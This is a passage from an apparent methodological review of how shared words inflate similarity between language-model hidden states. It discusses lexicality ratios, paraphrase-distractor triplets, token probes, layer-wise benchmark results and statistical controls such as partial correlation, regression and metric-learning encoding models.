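If sharing a word adds *W* to similarity, sharing a meaning adds *S*, and the two effects add up, then the ratio is $R_{\text{lex}} = (W - S)/(W + S)$. It is 0 when words and meaning matter equally and 1 when only words matter. Rearranging gives $W/S = (1 + R_{\text{lex}})/(1 - R_{\text{lex}})$, so a ratio of 0.29 means a shared word adds about 1.8 times as much similarity as a shared meaning.

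| Model | Embeddings | First layer | Lowest value at any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| BERT-base | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA-base | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.25 |

In GPT-2, then, a shared word adds six to seven times as much similarity as a shared meaning at the first layer and less than twice as much at the last. The ratio's confidence interval stayed above zero at every layer of every model. The shared word's advantage did not always decline smoothly. In ELECTRA, the ratio fell to 0.25 halfway through and rose to 0.54 at the last layer. In Llama 2 13B, it was 0.26 a quarter of the way through, 0.48 halfway through and 0.26 at the last layer.

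Calculating these multiples from *W* and *S* assumes that the two effects are additive. Ait Hou and Hwa found only small departures from additivity, below 0.04 in cosine similarity. That is little reassurance for Llama 2 70B, where the gap between the two middle conditions was only 0.041. The ordering of the conditions doesn't depend on the assumption.

The first column of the table shows the ratio computed from the embeddings, where a word has the same vector whatever its sense. This ratio is below 1 only because synonyms have more similar embeddings than unrelated words do. In the left-to-right models, the first layer's ratio is above this baseline, and Ait Hou and Hwa take this as evidence that the models amplify word identity rather than merely inherit it. The evidence is thin, since the increase is about 0.02 or 0.03 in most of these models, though it is 0.10 in Llama 2 13B. BERT and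 ELECTRA show a decrease. Every model's ratio is below its baseline at the later layers for which the paper gives values, as we would expect if the layers gradually weakened an effect that began in the embeddings.

The design also somewhat favours shared words over shared meaning. Dictionary synonyms rarely match exactly in meaning, as a repeated word does in form, so some of the gap may reflect imperfect synonyms. Sentences with older vocabulary are a smaller worry, because the result also held for 20 nouns in Wikipedia sentences, at every layer of the three models tested.

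Ait Hou and Hwa's analysis of individual units helps to explain why meaning has so little effect on the similarity score. Fewer than 1% of the feed-forward units in GPT-2 clearly distinguished a word's two senses, meaning that a unit's average activations for the two senses were more than two standard deviations apart. A classifier using only these units identified the sense with 91% accuracy. A classifier using units that responded alike to both senses identified the sense with 42% accuracy, close to chance, but could still identify the word form about 85% of the time. Cosine similarity is computed over all the units, so information in under 1% of them can be easy for a classifier to find and still barely change the score.

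Word identity may also be concentrated in fairly few directions. For 62 words, Ait Hou and Hwa subtracted a synonym's average activations from the word's own, then found the main directions along which these differences varied. Removing 20 of these directions from GPT-2's 3,072-unit activations reduced the gap between the two middle conditions from 0.119 to 0.047, and removing 50 reversed it, to −0.028. Some reduction was inevitable, because the directions came from differences between words and their synonyms. In the paper's breakdown, same-word similarity rises and synonym similarity falls, which would have widened the gap, so the signs there are probably swapped.

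### A paraphrase against a distractor

Ait Hou and Hwa looked at single words, while Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested whole inputs in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*. Each test used a triplet: an anchor, a paraphrase of it, and a distractor that shares many of the anchor's words but has a different meaning.

| Anchor | Paraphrase | Distractor |
|---|---|---|
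| "Justin Fleming was originally from" | "Justin Fleming was native to" | "Andrew Durante is originally from" |
| "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building." | the same scene, with the building as the subject | "A motorcycle is parked outside of a building." |
| "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake." | the same scene, with the cupcake mentioned before the spoon | "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake." |

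The first triplet comes from CounterFact, a set of unfinished factual statements, and the other two from SugarCrepe++, a set of image captions. Rizwan and colleagues used 5,000 items from CounterFact, with 25 triplets for each, and 4,752 from SugarCrepe++.

A layer succeeds on a triplet if the anchor and paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. Writing $\delta_l$ for the distance between two pooled vectors at layer *l*, and *a*, *p* and *d* for the three texts, the success rate over a set *D* of triplets is

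$$SR_l = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(a,p,d) \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[\delta_l(a,p) < \min\{\delta_l(a,d),\, \delta_l(p,d)\}\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the condition is true and 0 otherwise. The distance is Euclidean, between vectors scaled to length 1, so it ranks pairs the same way as cosine distance. If the three distances fell in random order, the success rate would be one third. A rate below one third means that something is making the distractor closer than it would be by chance.

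The cupcake triplet shows how strongly shared words can raise similarity. Its anchor and distractor contain exactly the same words, so success is impossible before the first layer with mean pooling.

Rizwan and colleagues tested two general-purpose models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 12B. They used a base version of each, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. They also tested two embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B, which are trained to place texts with similar meanings close together.

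The base and instruction-tuned versions performed about equally well up to the middle layers. After that, the tuned versions improved faster, but failures on SugarCrepe++ remained common even near the last layer. With mean pooling, success often dipped in the middle layers before recovering, while with last-token pooling it mostly stayed flat or rose slowly there.

The embedding models were nearly perfect on CounterFact. On SugarCrepe++, they did best when the distractor changed the main object and much worse when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who does what or where something is. Training a model to compare meanings therefore reduced the influence of shared words but didn't remove it.

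Mean pooling did better than last-token pooling in the general-purpose models, especially on CounterFact. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that a single token contains too little of the sentence's context. The first triplet suggests a simpler explanation. Its anchor and distractor both end in "from", while the paraphrase ends in "to", so last-token pooling is biased towards the distractor. Mean pooling is biased towards the paraphrase, because the anchor shares three of its five words with the paraphrase ("Justin", "Fleming" and "was") and only two with the distractor. In this example, a vector that recorded only words would succeed with mean pooling and might well fail with last-token pooling.

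For the same reason, success on CounterFact is weak evidence that a model represents meaning. A model can often succeed just by matching the names. SugarCrepe++ is more informative because distractors like the one about the motorcycle share nearly every word with the anchor.

A failure is also ambiguous, because the distractor can win either when the vectors encode words strongly or when they encode meaning weakly. The success rate doesn't distinguish between these causes, so Rizwan and colleagues measured the influence of words and meaning separately.

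### Reading the words back out

To test how well each layer preserves word identity, Rizwan and colleagues trained a probe for each layer to recover the input token from its hidden state. Each probe applies a linear transformation to the state and picks the token whose embedding is closest in direction to the result. They trained the probes on Wikipedia passages and left the model unchanged.

Accuracy was high in the first layers, fell to its lowest around the middle of the network, recovered somewhat later and dropped again near the end. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, found a similar dip and recovery with a different test. They studied five models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters and trained probes on the last token's state to detect which of a set of words had occurred earlier in the input. They suggest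 that word information returns because the model is preparing to produce a specific next word.

Li and Subramani report a simpler decline. In 19 models tested on English, the accuracy of linear probes for a word's dictionary form started at 0.8 to 1.0 and fell with depth. It fell most in BERT and similar models, and least in left-to-right models with more than 5 billion parameters. The disagreement about later layers may not be real, because these probes treat "walk" and "walked" as the same answer, while a probe for token identity has to recover the exact token.

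Li and Subramani also ran a control in which every word form received a random label. Probes learned these labels about as well as the real dictionary forms, which weakens any claim that the hidden states group "walk" with "walked". The result is much weaker evidence against the claim that hidden states preserve word forms, because a probe can apply an arbitrary label to a new occurrence of a word only if it can recognise the word.

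Rizwan and colleagues' probes had the most trouble identifying tokens in the same layers that had the most failures on the triplets. It isn't obvious how the words can still dominate similarity there if they are hard to recover.

Low accuracy on a word-identity probe is not a sign that a similarity score is free of lexical overlap, the extent to which two inputs contain the same word forms. The probe must pick the right token out of a vocabulary of many thousands, using a linear transformation. Shared words can raise similarity as long as the same words tend to produce similar vectors. Almost any smooth transformation of the input has this effect, even one that scrambles the words too much for a linear probe to recover them. A layer can also fail many triplets even if words influence it only modestly, as long as meaning influences it less.

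### Are the middle layers the best or the worst?

To measure meaning, Rizwan and colleagues used tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a standard collection of tests for text vectors. Scores for classification, retrieval and similarity judgements improved over the early layers, fell in the middle and recovered towards the final layers. Scores for reordering search results (reranking) stayed flat, and clustering scores were noisy but generally rose. The best layer was usually among the last few, but not always the very last. They conclude that both words and meaning are hard to read about 40% to 60% of the way through the network.

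Other researchers have found the best representations in about the same place. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several models on 32 MTEB tasks. An intermediate layer beat the last layer on nearly every task, by an average of 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. Cheng and colleagues found that probes for word order and plausibility reached their best accuracy, or close to it, in a phase that covers all of the proposed valley, from about layer 7 to layer 20 of 32 in most of their models. Accuracy stayed roughly level in later layers.

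Inputs with few words in common also provide evidence of shared meaning in the middle layers. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) found that the hidden states of sentences were more similar to those of their translations than to those of unrelated sentences in the other language, especially in the middle layers. Shared words can't explain much of this, since translations have little text in common beyond names, numbers and punctuation. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes wide areas of high similarity between English paraphrases. Its analysis suggests that the central layers build information about meaning, which persists almost to the end of the network.

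These results and the triplet failures can both hold. The translation study tests whether a sentence is closer to its translation than to an unrelated sentence, while the triplets test whether it is closer to its paraphrase than to a sentence with nearly the same words. A layer that represents a sentence's general topic and content well could easily pass the first test and still fail the second, because changing "inside" to "outside" moves the vector so little.

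This explanation doesn't cover the MTEB results, where the two groups disagreed despite using the same benchmark. Rizwan and colleagues used newer models and fewer tasks, which may explain some of the disagreement. Some may also come from different definitions of the middle layers. A peak 75% of the way through a network would be "intermediate" to Skean and colleagues but well past the valley to Rizwan and colleagues. Both groups agree that the last layer is often not the best.

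The dispute is also about compression. Skean and colleagues measured how evenly the hidden states of a single input's tokens spread over different directions. If $\mu_i$ is the share of the states' total squared length along the *i*-th of a set of perpendicular directions (technically, the normalised eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products between tokens), this "prompt entropy" is

$$H = -\sum_i \mu_i \log \mu_i$$

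Entropy is low when a layer's representations lie almost entirely along one direction. In left-to-right models, it drops sharply in the middle layers. Skean and colleagues interpret this drop as the model discarding noise and keeping what matters, which would explain why those layers perform well. Rizwan and colleagues found the same drop but place the strongest representations later, after entropy has begun to rise again.

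Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, attribute the drop in entropy largely to a single token. In most of the models they studied, the hidden state of the marker at the start of the input grows to 1,000 to 10,000 times its usual length. That token then accounts for nearly all of the total squared length, so entropy has to be low whatever the other tokens contain. When they blocked the feed-forward network's contribution to the marker in the first layer of Llama 3 8B, entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. Low entropy in the middle layers is therefore weak evidence of how well the rest of the sentence is organised, which weakens both attempts to link entropy to the quality of a layer.

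Like Skean and colleagues, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues nonetheless say that text vectors work best during compression. But their compressed phase runs from about 20% to 85% of the network's depth, which includes the valley and much of the recovery after it.

The first token's enormous hidden state could also distort mean pooling. If *b* is that state and *s* is the sum of the other tokens' states, the mean over *T* tokens is $(b + s)/T$. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it depends only on the direction of $b + s$. If *b* is 1,000 times as long as each of nine other states, any two sentences have a cosine above 0.999. The small differences that remain depend on the sums of the other states rather than their averages, so a sentence with more tokens tends to be further away. This would penalise a paraphrase that is longer or shorter than the anchor, and favour a distractor that changes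 one word but not the length.

The mean in Rizwan and colleagues' formula runs over all tokens, and they don't mention leaving this marker out. If they included it, it could have caused some of the mid-depth dip seen with mean pooling. But it can't be the whole explanation, because a dip also appeared in the KaLM model, whose tokens can attend in both directions and whose entropy stays roughly constant. Accuracy also fell in the middle layers of Gemma 3 12B when they trained probes to identify the senses of individual words without pooling.

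Current evidence suggests that the middle layers contain a good deal of information about meaning, but that their similarity scores don't measure it reliably. Researchers who use these scores to choose a "semantic" layer should check the choice on inputs that share words but not meaning, or meaning but not words.

### Summaries and model edits

Rizwan and colleagues also tested whether shared words cause errors in practice, starting with the automatic scoring of summaries. BERTScore, a widely used measure, compares hidden states to match each token in one text to the most similar token in another, then combines the similarities into a score. It is supposed to give high scores to texts that express the same meaning in different words.

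For each of 500 news articles, a language model wrote a distractor that reused as many of the article's words as possible while being about something else. BERTScore gave the distractor at least as high a score as the human-written summary in 64% of cases. Its average scores were 0.691 for distractors and 0.649 for human-written summaries. BARTScore, which uses the probability that a model would generate the text, failed this test in 20% of cases.

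These texts are deliberately extreme, so the failure rates don't measure how often the measures go wrong on ordinary summaries. Rizwan and colleagues also seem to have scored each text against the article rather than against the summary, since a summary scored against itself would get 1. Researchers more often use BERTScore to compare a new summary with a human-written one. Scoring against the article gives the distractors, which reuse its wording, an especially large advantage, because a one-sentence summary can contain only a few of the article's words.

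The second case was model editing, which changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a particular prompt. A good edit doesn't change the model's answers to other prompts. Rizwan and colleagues used AlphaEdit to make 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, one after another. They then tested the model on prompts about other facts, some worded like an edited prompt and others differently.

| Effect on prompts about other facts | Similar wording | Different wording |
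|---|---|---|
| Model's top answer changed | 56.6% | 49.3% |
| Probability shifted among leading answers | 0.561 | 0.493 |
| An edited answer appeared among the top 50 tokens | 8.5% | 4.3% |

The second row gives the total variation distance, which is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if all the probability moves to other answers. All three measures were higher for prompts with similar wording. But the top answer also changed for almost half the prompts with different wording, so similar wording accounts for only about 7 percentage points of the 56.6%. Most of the unwanted change had some other cause, perhaps the large number of edits.

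Ait Hou and Hwa worked on the same problem by trying to make edits more precise. They edited what GPT-2 predicted for one sense of a word and measured the effect on the other sense. Restricting the edit to units that distinguished the two senses raised their selectivity score from 0.519 to 0.540, a small but statistically significant improvement. Editing only the units that responded similarly to both senses lowered it to 0.512.

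## Designs and statistics that separate words from roles

To avoid mistaking shared words for shared roles, researchers can choose sentences in which words and roles vary separately, or they can compute the distances first and then correct for word overlap. The two approaches work best together, because no set of sentences varies in only one respect and the correction depends on how well overlap is measured.

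### Crossing words and roles

A crossed design contains every combination of the values of two properties. The four sentences of the worked example cross word choice with roles. They use two sets of content words ("lawyer", "saved", "author" and "attorney", "rescued", "writer"), and each set appears once with the lawyer as the rescuer and once with the author as the rescuer. Knowing which words a sentence contains, without their order, is therefore not enough to tell who rescued whom.

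But RSA compares pairs, and the pairs aren't balanced. Two of the six pairs share only words, two share only roles, and two share neither. None shares both, because two sentences with the same words, grammar and roles would be the same sentence. The word RDM and the role RDM therefore correlate at −0.50.

Adding sentences weakens this correlation. If *n* sentences combine every wording of an event with every arrangement of its roles, the two RDMs correlate at $-1/\sqrt{n}$. Ten wordings with two arrangements each give 20 sentences and a correlation of −0.22.

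Letting something else vary is usually easier, and it allows some pairs to share both words and roles. Suppose we add the passive version of each of the four sentences. "The lawyer saved the author" and "the author was saved by the lawyer" then share their roles and, apart from "was" and "by", their words. Of the 28 pairs, 4 now share both, and the correlation between the two RDMs shrinks to −0.17, but grammar now affects the distances too.

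Ait Hou and Hwa compared single words inside longer sentences, so even pairs with the same word and the same meaning were not identical inputs. This let them test all four combinations of same or different word and same or different meaning. The order of the four combinations didn't change when they varied how far apart two dictionary senses had to be to count as different meanings.

### Swapping the participants

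The two sentences in a role-reversed pair have the same words, grammar and length. If a model's vectors for them differ, the difference can't come from which words are present.

A distance between the representations of two sentences with the same words can still come from word order. "Lawyer" comes early in "the lawyer saved the author" and late in "the author saved the lawyer", so a model that recorded only the positions of the nouns would separate the two sentences just as well as a model that recorded who saved whom. A distance above zero shows that the model is sensitive to order, and roles are only one possible reason for that sensitivity.

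Passive sentences can separate word order from roles, but they also add words. "The author was saved by the lawyer" describes the same event as "the lawyer saved the author", while "the author saved the lawyer" reverses the roles. Because the passive is two words longer and contains "was" and "by", its vector may be further from the original's than the role-reversed sentence's is, for reasons unrelated to roles. Denning and colleagues, who used both active and passive sentences, suggest that word overlap may explain one of their effects.

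A fairer test compares the active sentence with two passives:

| Compared with "the lawyer saved the author" | Word overlap | Noun order | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the author was saved by the lawyer" | all but "was" and "by" | reversed | same |
| "the lawyer was saved by the author" | all but "was" and "by" | same | reversed |

The two passives have the same words and length, so neither shares more words with the active sentence. If the active sentence is closer to the first passive, which keeps its roles, then roles outweigh noun order. If it is closer to the second, which keeps its noun order, then noun order outweighs roles, or perhaps the choice of subject does, since order and subject still change together.

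### Replacing words with near-synonyms

Replacing "the lawyer saved the author" with "the attorney rescued the writer" removes the shared content words and keeps the roles. The remaining similarity can't come from repeated nouns or verbs, but it can come from related ones, such as "lawyer" and "attorney".

The substitutes are also inexact. A writer may be a journalist who has never published a book, and people save money and files but don't rescue them. If a paraphrase is far from the original, part of the distance may reflect a difference in meaning.

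Crossing keeps this problem from affecting the estimate for roles. Sentences 3 and 4, "the attorney rescued the writer" and "the writer rescued the attorney", contain the same words, so poor synonyms would push both away from sentence 1 by similar amounts. With mean pooling, their distances from sentence 1 are exactly equal at layer 0 (again with a tiny exception for BERT). Poor synonyms therefore don't explain the gap between 0.40 for pairs with the same roles and 0.45 for pairs with reversed roles.

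The estimate for words is not protected in this way. In the example, changing the words adds 0.40 to the distance, which includes any change in meaning from the synonyms. It is safer to interpret the 0.40 as the effect of using different words than as the effect of word form alone.

Substituting synonyms also leaves function words such as "the", "was" and "by" in place. *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations* (2019) addresses this problem for classes of sentences that shared a grammatical structure but no content words. Shared function words could still have made these sentences look alike, so the study repeated the comparison with models trained on only 20 of the sentences. Similarity was higher in the fully trained models, and the study concludes that something besides function words was responsible.

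An untrained model is a useful baseline because it shows how similar the representations of the inputs are before training. But similarity above this baseline doesn't prove that the trained model represents structure, since training could also raise similarity by making the model more sensitive to function words.

### Comparing only pairs with equal overlap

Another remedy is to leave the sentences as they are and restrict the analysis to pairs with the same amount of overlap. Four pairs in the worked example share no content words:

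| Pair | Model distance | Role RDM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.40 | 0 |

The correlation between the model's distances and the role RDM is −0.40 over all six pairs and 1.0 over these four. It rises only because the calculation now excludes the two pairs that made it negative, which had nearly identical vectors and reversed roles.

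Some test sets control word overlap by design. *Multidirectional Associative Optimization of Function-Specific Word Representations* (2020) uses two sets of paired events with human similarity ratings. The events in each GS199 pair have the same subject and object and differ only in the verb, while those in each of the 108 KS108 pairs have no words in common. A system can't do well on either set just by counting shared words, but neither set tests roles. In GS199, the same nouns always fill the same positions, so success depends on comparing the verbs. In KS108, a system could do well by recognising that the words in the two events are related, without recording who did what.

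Equal overlap is hard to define, because it may matter which words two sentences share as well as how many. "The lawyer sued the author" and "the lawyer saved the doctor" each share two content words with "the lawyer saved the author", but the first changes the verb and the second changes a noun. If nouns and verbs affect the vectors differently, the pairs aren't matched. Longer sentences have many more such combinations, and a researcher who insists on matching all of them may have few pairs left.

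In this example, the restricted analysis also measures the effect of roles only among pairs that share no content words. The effect might be larger or smaller among pairs that do share them, but we can't test that with these four sentences because every pair with the same words has reversed roles.

The significance test has to preserve the word overlap too. Of the 24 ways to shuffle four sentence labels, 8 leave the word RDM unchanged. The correlation with roles is 1.0 for four of those shuffles and −1.0 for the other four, so the p-value is 0.5. With 20 such groups of four sentences, each about a different event, a researcher could swap the roles within each group independently. That would give more than a million arrangements, enough for a proper test.

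### Dropping pairs that share a label

Sometimes the unwanted similarity comes from a category rather than a word. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, faced this problem when they trained small transformers on three artificial languages. In the simplest language, each input contains an arbitrary ID number, a shade of a colour and a type of shape, such as "dark red" and "small circle". The model has to predict a single label, here "red circle". There are two colours and four shapes, which make eight labels, and 800 inputs.

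Zhao and colleagues asked whether the model would place a red circle closer to a red square than to a blue square. The training target does not reward this, because "red circle" and "red square" are just different labels. The theory of neural collapse predicts that, after long enough training, inputs with the same label will have the same vector, and the vectors for different labels will all be equally far apart.

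The semantic hypothesis was a table of similarities that counted how many attributes two inputs shared, from 0 to 2. Two inputs with the same label always share both attributes, so a model that recorded only the label would still match this table fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71 in this language.

Zhao and colleagues dealt with this by removing every pair with the same label. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the set of remaining pairs, $G_{ij}$ the similarity of inputs *i* and *j* in the model, and $S_{ij}$ the number of attributes they share. The corrected score is

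$$\rho_{\text{diff}} = \text{corr}\left( \{G_{ij}\}_{(i,j) \in \mathcal{D}}, \; \{S_{ij}\}_{(i,j) \in \mathcal{D}} \right)$$

They also compared pairs with different labels, subtracting the average similarity of pairs that share no attribute from the average for pairs that share at least one. This gap would be zero for a model that recorded only the label.

In all three languages, both measures rose early in training and weakened later, as the uncorrected scores had. The early match with the semantic table therefore did not arise only because inputs with the same label clustered together. Similarity by label was generally strongest near the output. In the simplest language, the gap could remain visible in earlier and intermediate layers after the final layer mainly reflected the labels.

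Dropping these pairs removes shared labels, but some of the remaining pairs still share words. For example, "dark red small circle" and "dark red small square" have different labels, so they stay in the analysis, yet both contain the token for dark red. Each colour and shape has three variants, so if these are equally common, about a third of the pairs that share a colour also share the exact colour token. This overlap exists before training, so it can't explain the early rise by itself, but training could strengthen its effect on the vectors. Ruling that out would also require dropping the pairs that share a token.

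Their theoretical analysis uses a much simpler model that ignores word order, and its inputs contain the attributes themselves, "red" and "circle", instead of their variants. Apart from the identification number, two inputs then share exactly as many words as attributes. The semantic table and a table of word overlap are therefore identical, so no analysis could distinguish them.

In ordinary English, dropping every pair of sentences with a word in common would leave little data, because almost every pair shares "the". Dropping only the pairs with a shared noun or verb keeps more of the data, but shared function words remain a possible explanation for similar representations.

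### Partial correlation

Partial correlation keeps all the pairs and corrects for what the word RDM predicts. If $r_{DR}$ is the correlation between distances and roles, $r_{DW}$ between distances and words, and $r_{WR}$ between words and roles, it is

$$r_{DR \cdot W} = \frac{r_{DR} - r_{DW} \, r_{WR}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{DW}^2)(1 - r_{WR}^2)}}$$

In the worked example, this is

$$\frac{-0.3974 - (0.9934)(-0.5)}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.9934^2)(1 - 0.5^2)}} = \frac{0.0993}{0.0993} = 1.0$$

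The correlation with roles has gone from −0.40 to a perfect 1.0. With Spearman correlations, it goes from 0.00 to 1.0.

This happens because the residuals in the two RDMs differ only in scale, which a correlation ignores. Pairs with different words have an average distance of 0.425. Subtracting it leaves −0.025 for pairs with the same roles and +0.025 for pairs with reversed roles. The same step leaves −0.5 and +0.5 in the role RDM. Pairs that share words have residuals of zero in both RDMs.

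The value of 1.0 therefore does not measure the size of the effect. If the reversed-role pairs with different words had a distance of 0.401 instead of 0.45, the partial correlation would still be 1.0, even though roles would hardly matter.

A lower partial correlation wouldn't mean a smaller effect either. Suppose the two same-role pairs had distances of 0.30 and 0.50 instead of 0.40 each. Their average is the same, so reversing the roles still adds 0.05 on average, but the partial correlation falls to 0.33 because more of the variation in distance is explained by neither hypothesis. A partial correlation measures how consistently distance changes with roles once words are accounted for, so it can be evidence that roles have an effect, but not that the effect is large.

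Researchers can control for several RDMs at once. *Using Single-Trial Representational Similarity Analysis with EEG to track semantic similarity* (2021) does this with brain recordings of people reading words. At each moment, it correlates the upper triangle of the brain RDM with the RDM of one property of the words, while controlling for the RDMs of several other properties. Researchers could run the same analysis at each layer of a language model, with controls such as word overlap, noun order and sentence length.

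*Analyzing analytical methods* (2020) uses a close relative, the coefficient of partial determination. The study concerns neural networks for spoken language, where similarity in sound might be confused with similarity between the pictures that the recordings describe. If *e* is the squared error of a regression, the coefficient is

$$R^2_{\text{partial}}(Y, X \mid Z) = \frac{e_{Y \sim Z} - e_{Y \sim X + Z}}{e_{Y \sim Z}}$$

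Here *Y* is similarity in sound, *X* is similarity in the network and *Z* is similarity between the pictures. The result is the share of the error remaining after a regression on *Z* alone that disappears when *X* is added. With one variable of interest, it equals the square of the partial correlation, so it is also 1.0 in the worked example and does not show whether the correlation is positive or negative.

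Both statistics remove only what the control RDM captures. A word RDM of 0s and 1s gives "lawyer" and "attorney" the same dissimilarity as "lawyer" and "banana". If pairs with the same roles also tend to contain related words, the correction won't remove the effect of those words, and it will look like an effect of roles.

Last-token pooling could cause this error. The same-role pairs end in near-synonyms, so a vector that reflected only the final word could put them at a distance of 0.40 and all other pairs at 0.45. The partial correlation with roles would then be 1.0.

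A better control is a word RDM computed from the embeddings, with the same pooling rule as the vectors under study. For last-token pooling, it would contain the distances between the embeddings of the final words, so "author" and "writer" would count as close. This control can remove too much if the question is about meaning in general, since their embeddings are similar partly because the words mean similar things. This is less of a concern for roles, because an embedding doesn't depend on who did what in the sentence.

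### Regression on several RDMs

To find the size of each effect, we can predict the distances from both hypothesis RDMs at once:

$$D_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_W W_{ij} + \beta_R R_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

$W_{ij}$ and $R_{ij}$ are the entries of the word and role RDMs, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the part that neither predicts. The example has only three kinds of pair, so we can solve for the coefficients by hand. Pairs with the same words and reversed roles give $\beta_0 + \beta_R = 0.05$. Pairs with different words and the same roles give $\beta_0 + \beta_W = 0.40$, and pairs that differ in both give $\beta_0 + \beta_W + \beta_R = 0.45$. The solution is $\beta_W = 0.40$, $\beta_R = 0.05$ and $\beta_0 = 0$.

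| | Words | Roles |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with model distances | 0.99 | −0.40 |
| Partial correlation, controlling for the other | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Regression weight | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Variance explained by this RDM alone | 98.7% | 15.8% |
| Variance added when the other is already included | 84.2% | 1.3% |

The weights are in the units of the distances and equal the differences found earlier by comparing pairs directly. The weight for roles is one eighth of the weight for words. The last row similarly shows that roles explain only another 1.3% of the variation once the regression includes words. The 15.8% for roles alone is misleading because it comes from a correlation with the wrong sign.

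The fit is perfect because the regression has three numbers to adjust and only three distinct distances to match. Real data would leave some error, and a significance test would again have to permute or resample whole sentences.

The weights also depend on scale. Both hypothesis RDMs in the example run from 0 to 1, so their weights are comparable. If the word RDM instead counted the words that differ, its weight would be the effect of changing one word. Distances between the model's representations may shrink or grow from layer to layer, which changes both weights together. The ratio of the weights is then easier to compare across layers than either weight alone.

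The equation assumes that the effects of words and roles are additive. We could test this with a term for pairs that differ in both, but we would also need pairs that share both, and the original four sentences have none. Adding the passives would create such pairs and introduce a third RDM for grammar.

### Metric-learning encoding models

Metric-learning encoding models (MLEMs) extend this kind of regression to a dozen or more features of a sentence. Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations*, introduced them. The procedure has five steps:

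1. Generate sentences from templates and record the features of each, such as its tense and whether its subject is singular or plural.
2. For each pair of sentences, list the differences in a vector $\delta_{ij}$. An entry is 0 if the sentences match on that feature and 1 if they don't. For a graded feature, such as word frequency, it can be the size of the difference.
3. Compute the distances between the model's vectors for the sentences at one layer.
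4. Find the weights that make distances predicted from the features match the model's distances as closely as possible.
5. Shuffle the differences for one feature and measure how much worse the prediction becomes. This drop is the feature's importance.

The predicted distance in the fourth step is

$$\hat{D}_{ij} = \sqrt{\delta_{ij}^{\top} M \, \delta_{ij}}$$

where *M* is a table of weights. The entries on its diagonal apply to single features, and the others apply to combinations of two. A mathematical restriction on *M* (positive definiteness) ensures that the predictions behave like real distances. They can't be negative, and the direct route between two sentences is never longer than a detour through a third.

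If *M* is diagonal and every feature is 0 or 1, the squared distance is the sum of the weights of the features that differ. For the four sentences, this is equivalent to the regression. The squared Euclidean distance between two vectors of length 1 is twice their cosine distance, so the squared distances are 0.10, 0.80 and 0.90. Weights of 0.80 for words and 0.10 for roles reproduce them exactly, in the same eight-to-one ratio as in the regression.

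The BERT study used this diagonal version. One of its datasets has 7,680 sentences in which a relative clause attaches to either the subject ("the woman who sees the princess admires the actress") or the object ("the woman sees the princess who the actress admires"). The importance of the attachment site rose about a thousandfold at layer 5. By layer 7, the sentences grouped first by whether the subject was singular or plural, then by attachment site, and then by verb. Structure can therefore matter more than the choice of verb, at least in one layer of BERT and among template sentences with a small vocabulary.

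The same study trained linear classifiers to detect the attachment site, and they did so perfectly at every layer. They therefore showed no change at layer 5, even though the attachment site had little effect on the distances before then. Classifiers detect whether information is available, while distances reflect how much of the vector it takes up. Ait Hou and Hwa's similarity scores had the opposite weakness, since a classifier could find word senses that barely affected cosine similarity.

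In *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 43 left-to-right models, not all of them transformers, with 100 million to 14 billion parameters. The sentences again had relative clauses, with 12 recorded features, and the vectors came from the closing full stop. This time *M* could include combinations of features, and the researchers chose the weights to maximise the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual distances.

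On sentences held out from the fitting, that correlation was about 0.2 in the shallow and deep layers and between 0.5 and 0.7 in the middle ones. In many models, the two main features of grammatical structure also mattered most in the middle layers. The low correlations in the other layers mean that most of the variation in distance came from something other than the 12 features, or from a pattern that the weights couldn't capture.

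One of the 12 features, the type of relative clause, comes close to a test of roles. In "the woman who sees the girl likes the queen", the woman sees the girl. In "the woman who the girl sees likes the queen", the girl sees the woman, though the words are the same. This feature was the most important one at layer 14 of Pythia 6.9B but had little importance at layer 16 of Qwen3 4B. At layer 11 of Qwen3 4B, the verb, "see" or "like", had large importance instead. So models differ in how far structure or word choice governs distance, even with the same sentences and method.

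Clause type doesn't show who fills which role, since two sentences of the first kind match on it even if a woman sees a girl in one and a girl sees a woman in the other. Changing the clause type also changes the grammar and word order. Someone who sees or likes another person is not an agent in the strict sense, because neither verb describes a deliberate act.

Pooling affected this method as well. Jalouzot and colleagues tried joining the hidden states of all the tokens end to end, but gave this up because the distances then depended on which tokens the sentences contained rather than on the linguistic features. Using only the full stop's hidden state made word identity less dominant in the vectors, but it also left out whatever the model stored at the other tokens.

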